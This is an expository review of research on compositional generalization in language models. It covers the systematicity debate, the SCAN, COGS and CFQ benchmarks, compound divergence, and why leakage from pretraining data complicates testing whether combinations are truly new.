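# Measuring compositional generalization in large language models: few-shot prompts compared with splits of pretraining data

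## Language models, prompts and the idea of combining known parts

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. A person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice" because they already know what "twice" means. Lake and Baroni (2017) opened *Generalization without Systematicity* with this example, then tested whether neural networks could do the same. Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

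A test of this ability works only if the combination is new to whoever takes the test. Someone who has never heard "dax" cannot have heard "dax twice", so a right answer has to come from putting the parts together. It is much harder to tell what is new to a large language model, because the text it learned from is too large for anyone to read through and its developer often keeps it private. One proposed remedy is to introduce invented words in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and test the model on combinations of them.

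*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, describes a learner that studies two invented verbs, "dax" and "flug", and the phrase "flug twice", and then has to carry out "dax twice". The learner can do this if it has worked out from "flug twice" what "twice" means and how an adverb combines with a verb. A learner that only stored each example in a lookup table would fail, because the table would have no entry for "dax twice". The survey acknowledges that three examples are probably too few to determine the rules, because "flug twice" might be an idiom.

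### A property of languages and a behaviour of learners

In philosophy and linguistics, compositionality is primarily a property of a language. The principle usually states that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses this statement as its reference point. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the principle with "the kitten sleeps quietly". A function combines the meanings of "the" and "kitten" into the meaning of the subject. The meanings of "sleeps" and "quietly" combine in the same way, and a further function combines the two results into the meaning of the sentence.

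The principle does not specify what the parts are. "Sleeps" can count as one unit or as "sleep" plus the present tense, and a fixed phrase like "a lot of" can count as a single unit. Anyone who designs a test must also choose which parts to treat as basic. These basic parts, which can be words, rules or operations, are called primitives, and a particular way of putting them together is called a combination.

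The principle does not cover learners either. A language can be perfectly compositional even if one of its speakers has memorized it sentence by sentence. Russin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates combine to form a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining a name to a predicate. Another might know a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence. We can't tell them apart by their behaviour as long as they use only those hundred sentences. Evans suggested teaching both speakers one new sentence, *Fz*, in which *z* is a new name and *F* an old predicate, and then checking whether they understand *Gz* and *Hz*, which combine the new name with other old predicates. The first speaker should understand them, but the second has no way to. Russin and colleagues point out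 that machine-learning researchers now use very similar tests.

Compositional generalization, which Evans's test is designed to measure, is the correct handling of combinations that a learner did not meet in training, when it did meet their parts and the ways of combining them. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) includes both conditions in its definition. The second matters as much as the first, because a child who fails on "dax twice" when nobody has taught her "twice" is missing a word, and her failure is no evidence about whether she can combine the words she has.

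The term "compositionality" is used in different ways. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, apply it to a model's ability to recognize and use compositional structure in a task. They regard accuracy on new combinations as imperfect evidence of that ability, since a correct output does not reveal which rule the model found. The Open Encyclopedia draws a similar distinction for people. Speakers show "process" compositionality if they actually perform the computations that a compositional analysis describes, and "outcome" compositionality if their inputs and outputs merely look as if they did. For example, "Better late than never" can plausibly be analyzed into parts, but many people who use it may have memorized it whole.

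### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

A philosophical dispute made this behaviour worth testing in machines. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which argued against the view that the mind is, at the psychological level, a neural network. A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and the network learns by changing its weights.

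Fodor and Pylyshyn started from what they called systematicity, meaning that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned a language by memorizing an enormous phrase book, however, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that recombine, and they held that the representations in neural networks have no such structure.

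Russin and colleagues present the argument as a dilemma. Either neural networks will fail to reproduce the behaviour, or they will reproduce it only by implementing a traditional symbol system, in which case they explain nothing new. The first half is a prediction that experiments can test. David Chalmers objected to the reasoning itself, because an argument from the basic features of networks would also rule out networks that implement symbol systems, which everyone in the debate agreed were possible. The observation about speakers may not hold in every case either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch".

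Early results supported the prediction, as the networks that Lake and Baroni trained in 2017 failed badly on items like "dax twice". In 2023 the two researchers reported success with a differently trained network in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. *Explainability Through Systematicity* grants that the challenge has lost much of its force as a prediction, but holds that Fodor's theoretical arguments about what must underlie thought are separate. Linguists have long argued that people understand unfamiliar sentences because language is compositional. The Stanford entry observes that this argument is weakened if a language model can handle unfamiliar sentences without processing them compositionally.

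### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A word missing from its vocabulary, such as "dax", can be entered as a string of shorter tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that made prompting with examples popular, had 175 billion weights.

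Pretraining sets a model's weights using the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over the whole corpus. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller dataset, often for one particular task. Post-training is what developers do to a model between pretraining and release. It usually includes fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's outputs to adjust the weights further. Whatever a model learns at any of these stages is in-weights learning.

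A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples followed by a query, and it does not change the model's weights. In an illustration from Russin and colleagues, the prompt lists several restaurant reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabeled review. The model continues the text with a label. Learning a task or concept from the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

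A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, because its output depends on the whole input as well as on the weights. Most language models have an attention mechanism, which lets the computation at one position in the text use information from earlier positions, so the worked examples affect how the model processes the query. Some of the components involved, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token in the prompt and retrieve what came after it, which lets the model continue a pattern that has appeared once. What the model learns this way lasts only as long as the examples remain in its input, because the weights stay the same.

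Early studies of compositional generalization in language models relied on fine-tuning. *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (2022) instead put the examples in the prompt and tested whether larger models lost less accuracy on unfamiliar combinations. According to Xu and colleagues, testing with examples in the prompt is now widespread, partly because large models are difficult to fine-tune.

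The "dax" example can be put in a prompt. The prompt could state that "dax" means HOP and "flug" means CLAP, give CLAP CLAP as the answer to "flug twice", and then ask for "dax twice". The right answer is HOP HOP. The worked examples in the prompt serve the same purpose as the training set in the older experiments.

### The argument for testing in the prompt

Convenience is one reason to test in the prompt. There is also an argument that the prompt makes a better measuring instrument than the older method, which was to split a dataset into a training set and a test set and to withhold chosen combinations from training. It has three premises:

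1. Whether a test item requires compositional generalization depends on the model's training data.
2. For a large language model, experimenters cannot control that data well enough.
3. When a prompt introduces concepts that the model has never met, the experimenter decides what the model has seen of them.

Therefore a few-shot prompt built from such concepts gives a cleaner measurement of compositional generalization than a split of the training data does.

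Under the first premise, the difficulty of "dax twice" depends on what the learner has already encountered. The phrase is a new combination for a learner who has met "dax" only on its own, but a learner who heard "dax twice" yesterday may be relying on memory. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to know the learner's history as well as the test item and the answer. This was not a problem in the early experiments, because the small networks learned only from the experimenter's training set.

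Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, explain how pretraining can undermine tests that depend on controlling which words a model sees and where. In one test, the word "hedgehog" appears in the training set only within the subject of a sentence, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat", and the model must later handle sentences in which the hedgehog is the object. Researchers commonly run this test on T5 models, which were pretrained on a huge collection of web text that almost certainly includes "hedgehog" as an object too. The model may therefore have seen the word in the position that the test withholds, or seen it far more often than the experimenter intended. Only a full inspection of the pretraining data could rule out these problems.

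Xu and colleagues call the presence of supposedly unseen combinations in pretraining data "combination leakage", and they expect it to worsen as corpora grow. Secrecy is also an obstacle. *COGITAO* (2025), which presents a set of visual reasoning tasks, aims to judge models in light of a specific training distribution. According to its appendix, this is impossible for frontier models because their exact training data are opaque. The second premise requires only that experimenters know too little about the data to be sure which combinations are new.

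The third premise relies on a technique from psychology. Experimenters who study how people generalize often use invented words, assuming that no participant has encountered them before. Kim and colleagues call this assumption critical. If it holds, participants have encountered the words only in the experiment's examples, all of which the experimenter chose. Likewise, an experimenter can include "flug twice" in a prompt, leave out "dax twice", and know that the model has seen the first but not the second. However, the premise is about concepts, so an unfamiliar spelling is not enough to satisfy it.

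The conclusion only compares prompts with splits of training data, so it can hold even if prompts measure compositional generalization imperfectly and splits are still useful. It also relies on the unstated assumption that the examples in a prompt count as training data for the purposes of the test. This assumption is needed to connect the first premise, which is about training data, to the third, which is about prompts.

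The second premise alone does not favour prompts. Kim and colleagues accept a similar premise, but they still fine-tuned their models and replaced the familiar words in the dataset with invented ones. Xu and colleagues abandoned the split. They show a model the entire dataset and ask it to write a program that reproduces the data, so it no longer matters which combinations the model has seen. *COGITAO* includes tests in the prompt, but only as a baseline. The case for preferring prompts therefore depends on the third premise and on how far inventing a word lets an experimenter control what a model has seen.

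## Compositional generalization as a relation between training and test data

The first premise of the argument for prompts is that whether a test item requires compositional generalization depends on the model's training data. Formal definitions of the ability support this premise, because they all describe a training set and a test set together rather than a test item on its own.

### Two formal definitions

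*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* represents each type of combination as a pair (p, r), where p is a group of primitives and r is the rule that joins them. A test has to meet three conditions:

- C_train ∩ C_test = ∅: no combination appears in both training and test.
- P_test ⊆ P_train: every primitive in the test also appears in training.
- R_test ⊆ R_train: every rule in the test also appears in training.

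Suppose a model learns in training that "jump twice after run" means RUN JUMP JUMP and that "run and turn left" means RUN LTURN. "Jump twice and turn left" is then a legitimate test item, because the training data includes "jump twice", "turn left" and the use of "and", but not the whole phrase.

Xu and colleagues define the ability in terms of functions, using a formulation from *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023). An input x has K components, c₁ to c_K, and a compositional function has the form

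f(x) = g(φ₁(c₁), ..., φ_K(c_K))

Each φ translates one component, and g assembles the translations into an output. In "dax twice", φ₁ turns "dax" into HOP, φ₂ turns "twice" into an instruction to repeat, and g carries out the instruction to give HOP HOP. The model has to produce the right output for new combinations after seeing every value of every component at least once. Learning the functions separately leaves much less to learn, because a model that knows g needs only seven translations to handle all twelve phrases made from four verbs and three adverbs.

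Both definitions require the training set to cover the parts, and *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) applies the same requirement to a test of image generators. Incomplete coverage makes results hard to interpret. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested a language model on writing two-step programs that used 52 operations, only 17 of which had appeared in its one-step training programs. Given 64 attempts per task, the model solved 25.1% of the tasks whose outer operation was among those 17 and 13.2% of the others. The overall rate of 20.4% therefore mixes tasks that differ in how well training covered their parts.

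Seeing every part once may not be enough. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* assumes that the learner already knows g, and works out what training data would let it reconstruct each φ. The answer depends heavily on g, so a list of the values in a training set is not enough to determine whether the set is sufficient. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (2024) requires a model that learns only from the training distribution to be correct on the test distribution with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. A stronger version requires this for every permissible split of the data, whereas an ordinary experiment tests only one or a few.

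### The same command after different training

Lake and Baroni's experiments show how much the training set matters. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands built from thirteen words with sequences built from six actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" translates to LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

In one experiment, Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest. The best network translated 99.8% correctly. In another, they removed from training every command that combined "jump" with anything else. The training data still included "jump" by itself, in about 10% of presentations, and "walk", "run" and "look" in all their other combinations, so it contained plenty of examples of "twice", "and" and "opposite left". The best network translated 1.2% of the withheld "jump" commands correctly.

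We can't tell from a test command alone whether a correct answer required composition, because that depends on what the network saw in training. For example, a network trained on all of SCAN has already seen the command "jump opposite left and run twice" and could answer from memory. A network trained on a random 80% of SCAN may not have seen this command, but it has seen "jump opposite left" and "run twice" in other commands. For a network that has seen "jump" only on its own, even "jump opposite left" is new.

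Lake and Baroni also varied the training data in smaller steps by putting some of the composed "jump" commands back. With 8 of them in training, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%. It rose to 77.8% with 16 and to 88.4% with 32.

Lake and Baroni also ran the withholding experiment with "turn left", and the best network reached 90.3%. As in the "jump" experiment, the training data contain the command only in isolation. But the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left and jump left", while JUMP occurs only in the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni think this probably explains the difference in results. If so, an experimenter who records only where the withheld phrase appears will miss evidence that the model can use.

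The "hedgehog" test in *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) has the same design but uses sentences closer to ordinary English. Networks must translate sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that state who did what to whom. Exactly one of the 24,155 training examples contains "hedgehog", as a subject, whereas many other nouns appear as both subjects and objects. The test sentences use "hedgehog" as an object. This switch from subject to object is one of 21 cases in *COGS*, each with 1,000 test sentences.

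A Transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, was right on 96% of ordinary test sentences but on only 31% of those with "hedgehog" and similar nouns as objects. Its accuracy across all 21 cases was 35%. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of training examples for each withheld word from one to 100, that average rose to 63%. The extra examples showed the words only in their permitted roles, so the tested combinations were still absent from training. Experimenters therefore need to know how often the parts appeared in the training data, as well as whether the combination did.

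These experiments support the first premise and suggest that "training data" must include everything a model has learned from. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of generalization tests for language-processing systems, classifies tests partly by whether the test data differ from the training data or from the pretraining data. Splitting a fine-tuning dataset controls only the difference between training and test data.

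### Measuring how much the combinations differ

SCAN and COGS withhold combinations that the experimenters chose by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how suitable any split is for testing compositional generalization. They call primitives "atoms" and combinations "compounds". In a good split, the atoms are about equally common in training and test, while the compounds differ as much as possible. If the atoms were not matched, a model might fail simply because some words or rules were rare in training.

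To compare two frequency distributions, they use a formula called the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ and qₖ are the frequencies of item k in the training and test data, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atom divergence and to 0.1 for compound divergence.

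They illustrate the idea with four questions. The training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test set contains "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" For simplicity, leave out the names and count four atoms: the "who" pattern, the "did" pattern, "direct" and "produce". Each accounts for a quarter of the atoms in training and a quarter in the test:

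C₀.₅ = 4 × √(¼ × ¼) = 1, so the atom divergence is 1 − 1 = 0.

For the compounds, count each pairing of a question pattern with a verb. Training contains who + direct and did + produce, each with frequency ½. The test contains did + direct and who + produce, also with frequency ½ each. Every pairing has a frequency of zero in one of the two sets, so each term of the sum is zero:

C₀.₁ = 0, so the compound divergence is 1 − 0 = 1.

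Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms because atom frequencies should match closely, and this value treats training and test symmetrically. For compounds, they consider it more important whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its frequency matches, so they use α = 0.1. With this small exponent, even a compound that is rare in training counts as present, because a tiny frequency raised to the power 0.1 is still fairly large.

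Suppose a test contains two compounds equally often and training contains only one of them. The divergence is 0.46 with α = 0.1 and 0.29 with α = 0.5. If the missing compound makes up 1% of the training compounds, the divergence drops to 0.13 with α = 0.1, but only to 0.23 with α = 0.5. With α = 0.1, a compound that is rare in training therefore counts as largely familiar, so a little leakage from pretraining could greatly reduce the true divergence of a split.

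Keysers and colleagues built a dataset for this method, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It contains 239,357 English questions, each with an answer and a query that would retrieve the answer from Freebase, a large database of facts. The model must translate each question into its query. A program generated each question by applying rules from a set of 443 and recorded which ones it used. The rules serve as atoms, and the compounds are groups of connected rule applications. Small compounds often occur only as parts of larger ones, so the method gives them less weight to avoid double counting.

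To make a split, an algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds one question at a time, choosing the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes questions to avoid getting stuck. The three splits with maximum compound divergence had compound divergences of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.70, with an atom divergence of 0.02. Older ways of splitting the data gave much lower compound divergences. Placing all questions with long queries in the test set gave 0.18, and keeping all questions with the same query pattern in the same set gave less than 0.01.

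Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer on these splits and on comparable splits of SCAN. The LSTM is an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time, and the Universal Transformer is a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. The table gives their mean accuracy in percent.

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
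|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

All three networks trained on about 96,000 CFQ questions, with nearly the same mix of atoms as the test set. In splits of intermediate difficulty, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for 11% to 22%.

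Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, generated over a hundred variants of SCAN and found that Transformers generalize better when the training data contain more ways of constructing a type of phrase. They argue that this contradicts the earlier claim that higher compound divergence goes with lower accuracy. Divergence describes how a split differs from a random one, but it may be a poor predictor of how hard the split is.

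Pretrained models also do far better on the CFQ splits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights averaged 81.1% on the three maximum-divergence splits. Its size may explain part of the improvement over the much smaller networks of 2019. But the divergence of 0.7 is only between the test set and CFQ's own training set. Nobody has calculated the divergence between the test set and Llama's pretraining data, so the improvement could reflect better composition, greater familiarity with the test material, or both.

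### Who decides what the primitives are?

Every definition so far assumes a list of primitives. *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (2024) makes this explicit by requiring that each example derive from "well-defined, predetermined concepts". Choosing different concepts can change the results.

In the example of the four questions about films, the compound divergence was 1 because we counted only pairings of a question pattern with a verb. But in both sets, "who" also occurs with "Inception", and "did" occurs with "Christopher Nolan" and "Goldfinger". If we count pairings of patterns with names too, the training and test sets each contain five equally common compounds and share three of them. The compound divergence then falls from 1 to 0.4, although the questions are the same.

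Researchers have applied the divergence measure to different kinds of primitives, so a high divergence in one study does not mean the same thing as a high divergence in another. In CFQ, the primitives are the rules of the program that generates the examples. Keysers and colleagues deliberately kept these rules few and independent of context. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) takes its primitives from the output. In a query about geography, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses 97 classes of verbs and 300 classes of nouns that describe the contents of videos.

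The natural units of a task may also be smaller than those listed in a test. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can imagine it by thinking of a chicken eating rice. They argue that compositional generalization requires breaking high-level concepts down into simpler ones that can recombine in similar contexts. If "peacock" and "eating rice" are each a single primitive, the person has encountered both and needs only to combine them. On their account, the person must also know that a peacock has a beak and pecks as a chicken does, or something similar. A test that lists only "peacock" and "eating rice" as primitives would not show whether the learner had that knowledge.

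The same problem arises with rules. In one COGS case, the training set contains modified objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but no modified subjects. The test includes "The cake on the table burned". Kim and Linzen describe two rules that a learner might have acquired. Under the first, any noun phrase can take a modifier, and under the second, a noun phrase in object position can. If the general rule is the right description, the test sentence requires a familiar rule in a new place and meets the third condition of the set definition. If English had a separate rule for each position, the rule for subjects would be missing from training, and the sentence would not test compositional generalization.

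Najoung Kim (2022) concludes in a set of lecture slides that what counts as compositional generalization for an expression depends on the theory of composition one assumes. This adds to the first premise. Whether an item requires compositional generalization depends on both the training data and how the experimenter divides the task into parts, so the experimenter should state both.

### Degrees of novelty

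The set definition sorts combinations into seen and unseen, but unseen combinations can be more or less similar to the training data. In SCAN's random split, a test command might be "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". The full command does not appear in training, but each half appears there 83 times. The networks that did so well on this split had to join two long, familiar pieces, while the withheld "jump" commands required much more of them.

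Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, tested several levels of novelty in one experiment. They trained a small model on 6 × 6 puzzles similar to Sudoku, in which each group of puzzles follows its own mix of extra rules. The easiest test used new puzzles with a mix seen in training. The next used a new mix, such as rules A, B and D, in which every pair of rules had occurred together in training. A harder test paired rules that had never occurred together. The hardest introduced a rule absent from training whose components were present in other rules.

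The model received the rules either as a short symbolic description or through two solved puzzles. On new mixes of familiar pairs, it solved 99% of puzzles with the description and 95% with the solved puzzles. On new rules whose components had never occurred together, it did worse with the description than with no information about the rules, while the solved puzzles still helped. Pooling the results across these levels would have hidden the reversal in which format worked better.

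The hardest level also shows that degrees of novelty depend on the choice of primitives. One withheld rule requires each number in row 6 to be three more than the number above it in row 1, wrapping from 6 back to 1. The training data includes rules that link rows 1 and 6 by other amounts and rules that link other rows by three. If the primitives are the pair of rows and the amount, the withheld rule is a new combination and the test is legitimate, but if whole rules are the primitives, it is a new primitive and the test breaks the coverage condition.

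Test items can also be novel in different ways. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that the related term "combinatorial generalization" has no agreed definition and distinguishes two uses. In one, the objects and their relations stay fixed while their features vary. In the other, the structure itself changes, for example from two stacked blocks to three. COGS includes cases of the second kind. Its training sentences nest clauses up to two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and its test sentences nest them three to twelve deep. Kim and Linzen's networks got almost none of these test sentences right, but had some success on the "hedgehog" sentences. Under the set definition, both belong to the same category, because all their words and rules appeared in training.

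Compound divergence ranges from 0 to 1, so it is better suited to measuring how much training and test data differ. However, it compares whole distributions, and a split with a divergence of 0.7 can include some test items that closely resemble training items and others that do not. Interpreting a correct answer to a single item still requires knowing what similar items the training data contained.

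### Does the training data determine the right answer?

Training data can contain every part of a new combination without showing how the model's designers want the combination interpreted. In an example from Najoung Kim's slides, a learner has seen "crog" in training and must interpret "The crog kicked the victim." A compositional learner would take the crog to be the kicker. Another learner might assume that any sentence with "crog" means what the earlier "crog" sentence meant, and a third might choose whoever did the kicking most often in training. All three rules can fit the training data, so which one a learner applies depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit equally well.

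Geiger, Cases and colleagues argued in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) that a fair test should give models enough data to support the generalization it requires. Moisio and colleagues explain the formal version using a simple learner that breaks each example into steps and memorizes every pairing of a function with an argument. A training set is fair if it gives this learner a complete table for every step that the test requires.

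The "hedgehog" test is fair by this standard. "The hedgehog" has the same logical form as "the baby" and other simple noun phrases, and the training set shows how these behave as objects. "The cake on the table" has a different logical form because it includes a relation between two things. The training set never shows a phrase of this form as a subject, so the lookup table has no entry for it. Kim and Linzen call the first kind lexical generalization, since a familiar word goes into a familiar structure, and the second structural generalization, since the structure is new. According to Moisio and colleagues, all three structural cases in COGS are unfair by Geiger and colleagues' standard.

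Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts took this further in 2025. They argued that the difference between lexical and structural cases is fundamental and that the test with modified subjects is not well posed, which means that its training data do not settle the answer. Moisio and colleagues summarize their three pieces of evidence:

1. The lexical task becomes harder when the tested word no longer resembles other words of its class in how the training data use it.
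2. The structural task becomes easier when some of the test sentences go into training, which turns it into a lexical task.
3. Pretrained language models, which have met modified subjects in ordinary text, handle the COGS sentences well.

In their view, pretraining can legitimately disambiguate a task because it supplies evidence about English that the small training set leaves out. A child who hears "The cake on the table burned" has likewise heard other sentences that help them interpret it.

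Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the structural cases in COGS are harder than the lexical ones. They also find Geiger and colleagues unclear about whether the standard is sufficient or necessary for fairness. Geiger and colleagues formally define it as a sufficient condition but then refer to it as a minimal requirement. The difference matters because, if the condition is only sufficient, a training set can fail to meet it and still be fair.

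Their own experiments offer better evidence. They added variety to COGS, such as adjectives, plurals and new kinds of noun phrase, and found that a wider range of noun phrases improved accuracy on modified subjects. This diversity helped lexical and structural cases equally. So a training set can move a network toward the general rule about modifiers without containing the tested structure. That is a good reason to reject the memorizing learner as the measure of what is learnable, but the original COGS data, which include modifiers only on objects, still fit both the general rule and the narrow one.

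It is also uncertain what people would do with such data. In a collection of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found modified subjects only 13 times in declarative sentences, compared with over 100 modified objects. But children also hear fragments such as "a disk from a game", which are neither subjects nor objects. Kim and Linzen note that nobody had tested whether people who had never heard a modified subject would understand one. A network that scores zero on this case has failed to generalize according to English grammar, but it may have applied a different rule consistently, so we should hesitate to conclude that it cannot combine parts.

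The dispute bears on the first premise. The sentence "The cake on the table burned" may be unfair to a network trained only on COGS but fair to a pretrained model, because its pretraining data included modified subjects. The sentence can still be a new combination for the pretrained model if the primitives are words, but if the combination under test is a modifier with a subject, the model has already seen it and the test no longer measures what Kim and Linzen intended.

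### Different combinations with the same effect

The set definition compares combinations by their form. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, show that this can make a test much easier than it looks. Their models apply a sequence of functions to a short string of letters. One function, "sort", puts the letters in alphabetical order, and another, "mode", returns the most frequent letter. Sorting a string does not change which letter is most frequent, and sorting a single letter has no effect, so "sort, then mode" always gives the same result as "mode, then sort".

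Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent if they map inputs to outputs in the same way. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the combinations are formally disjoint, but training has already covered the exact mapping that the test requires, and the model only has to connect it with a new label. Sequences that are equivalent only for certain inputs also help the model on the test.

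To measure the effect, the researchers grouped together sequences whose outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 sampled strings. They trained small Transformers to give the final output directly, without intermediate steps. Accuracy was 4% when no group had members in both training and test, and 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training. When the researchers instead counted sequences as equivalent only if they matched on at least 95% of strings, accuracy on the supposedly separate test set was 84%, because this stricter criterion missed many partial equivalences.

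In another experiment, each function was a random one-to-one substitution of letters, so different sequences almost never had the same effect. Models that gave only the final answer scored zero on new sequences, even those with just two functions. Models that also learned from the intermediate results scored almost perfectly on new sequences of the lengths they had trained on. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test combination should count as unseen only if it produces an input–output mapping that no training combination produces. This is a sensible standard for test design, because a model that composes functions and a model that has learned a shortcut can both succeed on test sequences that have the same effect as training sequences.

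Pruthi and colleagues' second factor, module coverage, concerns where each function appears. The ordinary coverage condition requires only that a function such as "sort" occur somewhere in training. They also compare how often each function occurs in each position, and how often each pair of functions occurs side by side, between training and test. Accuracy declined for both kinds of model as the positions in the test differed more from those in training.

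This finding is in some tension with COGS. "Hedgehog" never appears in object position in the COGS training data, which is a failure of coverage by Pruthi and colleagues' measure, but Kim and Linzen created this gap deliberately to test whether models generalize across it. Such a gap is a fair challenge rather than a flaw if the rest of the training data shows that a part behaves the same way in any position. COGS provides this evidence through its many other nouns, but a random set of function sequences with a few gaps may not provide it.

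Pruthi and colleagues finally fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that includes several programs for the same function. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning set contained other programs for the tested functions, and only minimally when it did not. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this pattern. The researchers acknowledge that equivalence may not be the only cause, because they could not control for all differences in length and structure among real programs.

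Treating these scores as a measure of compositional generalization requires assuming that pretraining did not include practice at predicting program outputs. The model was tested before fine-tuning to check this assumption. A low score at that stage indicates that the model had not mastered the task, but it does not show whether the pretraining corpus contained the same programs or others that do the same thing.

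## Why pretraining data cannot be kept apart from the test

The second premise of the argument for prompts is that experimenters cannot control a large language model's training data well enough to know which combinations are new to it. The main threat is that the pretraining data already contains combinations that are supposed to be new in the test, a problem Xu and colleagues call combination leakage.

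This problem is wider than benchmark contamination, the presence of test items in the training data. Even if a developer deleted every copy of "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" from a corpus, the combination that question tests, a "did" question with the verb "direct", would still occur on any page that asks "Did Steven Spielberg direct Poltergeist?"

### Undisclosed corpora

Researchers used to look for contamination by analyzing the training data directly. According to *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), this became difficult as corpora grew, and harder still when companies began selling the best models and kept their corpora secret. Much of what outsiders know comes from developers' statements. OpenAI acknowledged that a bug in its filter had let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data. For GPT-4, it reported that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally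 entered the training data, and that it had deliberately included the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K.

Disclosure has since declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly rated companies may account for part of the fall. Training data is among the subjects companies are most opaque about.

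California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). California's law calls for high-level summaries and does not expressly require a searchable list of works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Such a summary might show that a model was trained on film databases, but an experimenter needs to know whether the data contained "did" questions that use the verb "direct".

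### Exact, near-duplicate and semantic exposure

Some developers publish their pretraining corpora, so anyone can search them for a string of words. But a string search finds only some of the forms in which a combination can appear in the data.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish two kinds of overlap between training and test data. In exact contamination, the same item appears in both. In syntactic contamination, the training data contain a version of a test item with changes such as different punctuation, synonyms or a light paraphrase. For example, two requests for a Python function might differ only in that one begins with "You are a helpful code assistant". Chen and colleagues count such near-duplicates as contamination, but acknowledge that others disagree, because it is hard to tell whether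 a model that answers correctly is remembering or reasoning.

Semantic exposure, in which the content of a test item occurs in training but in different words, is even harder to find with a search. For the test question "Who produced Inception?", the training data might include a sentence that names the film's producers, a database query that retrieves them, or the same question in French. It might also include a worked example about who produced some other film. The database query is especially relevant to CFQ, where the model's task is to write one.

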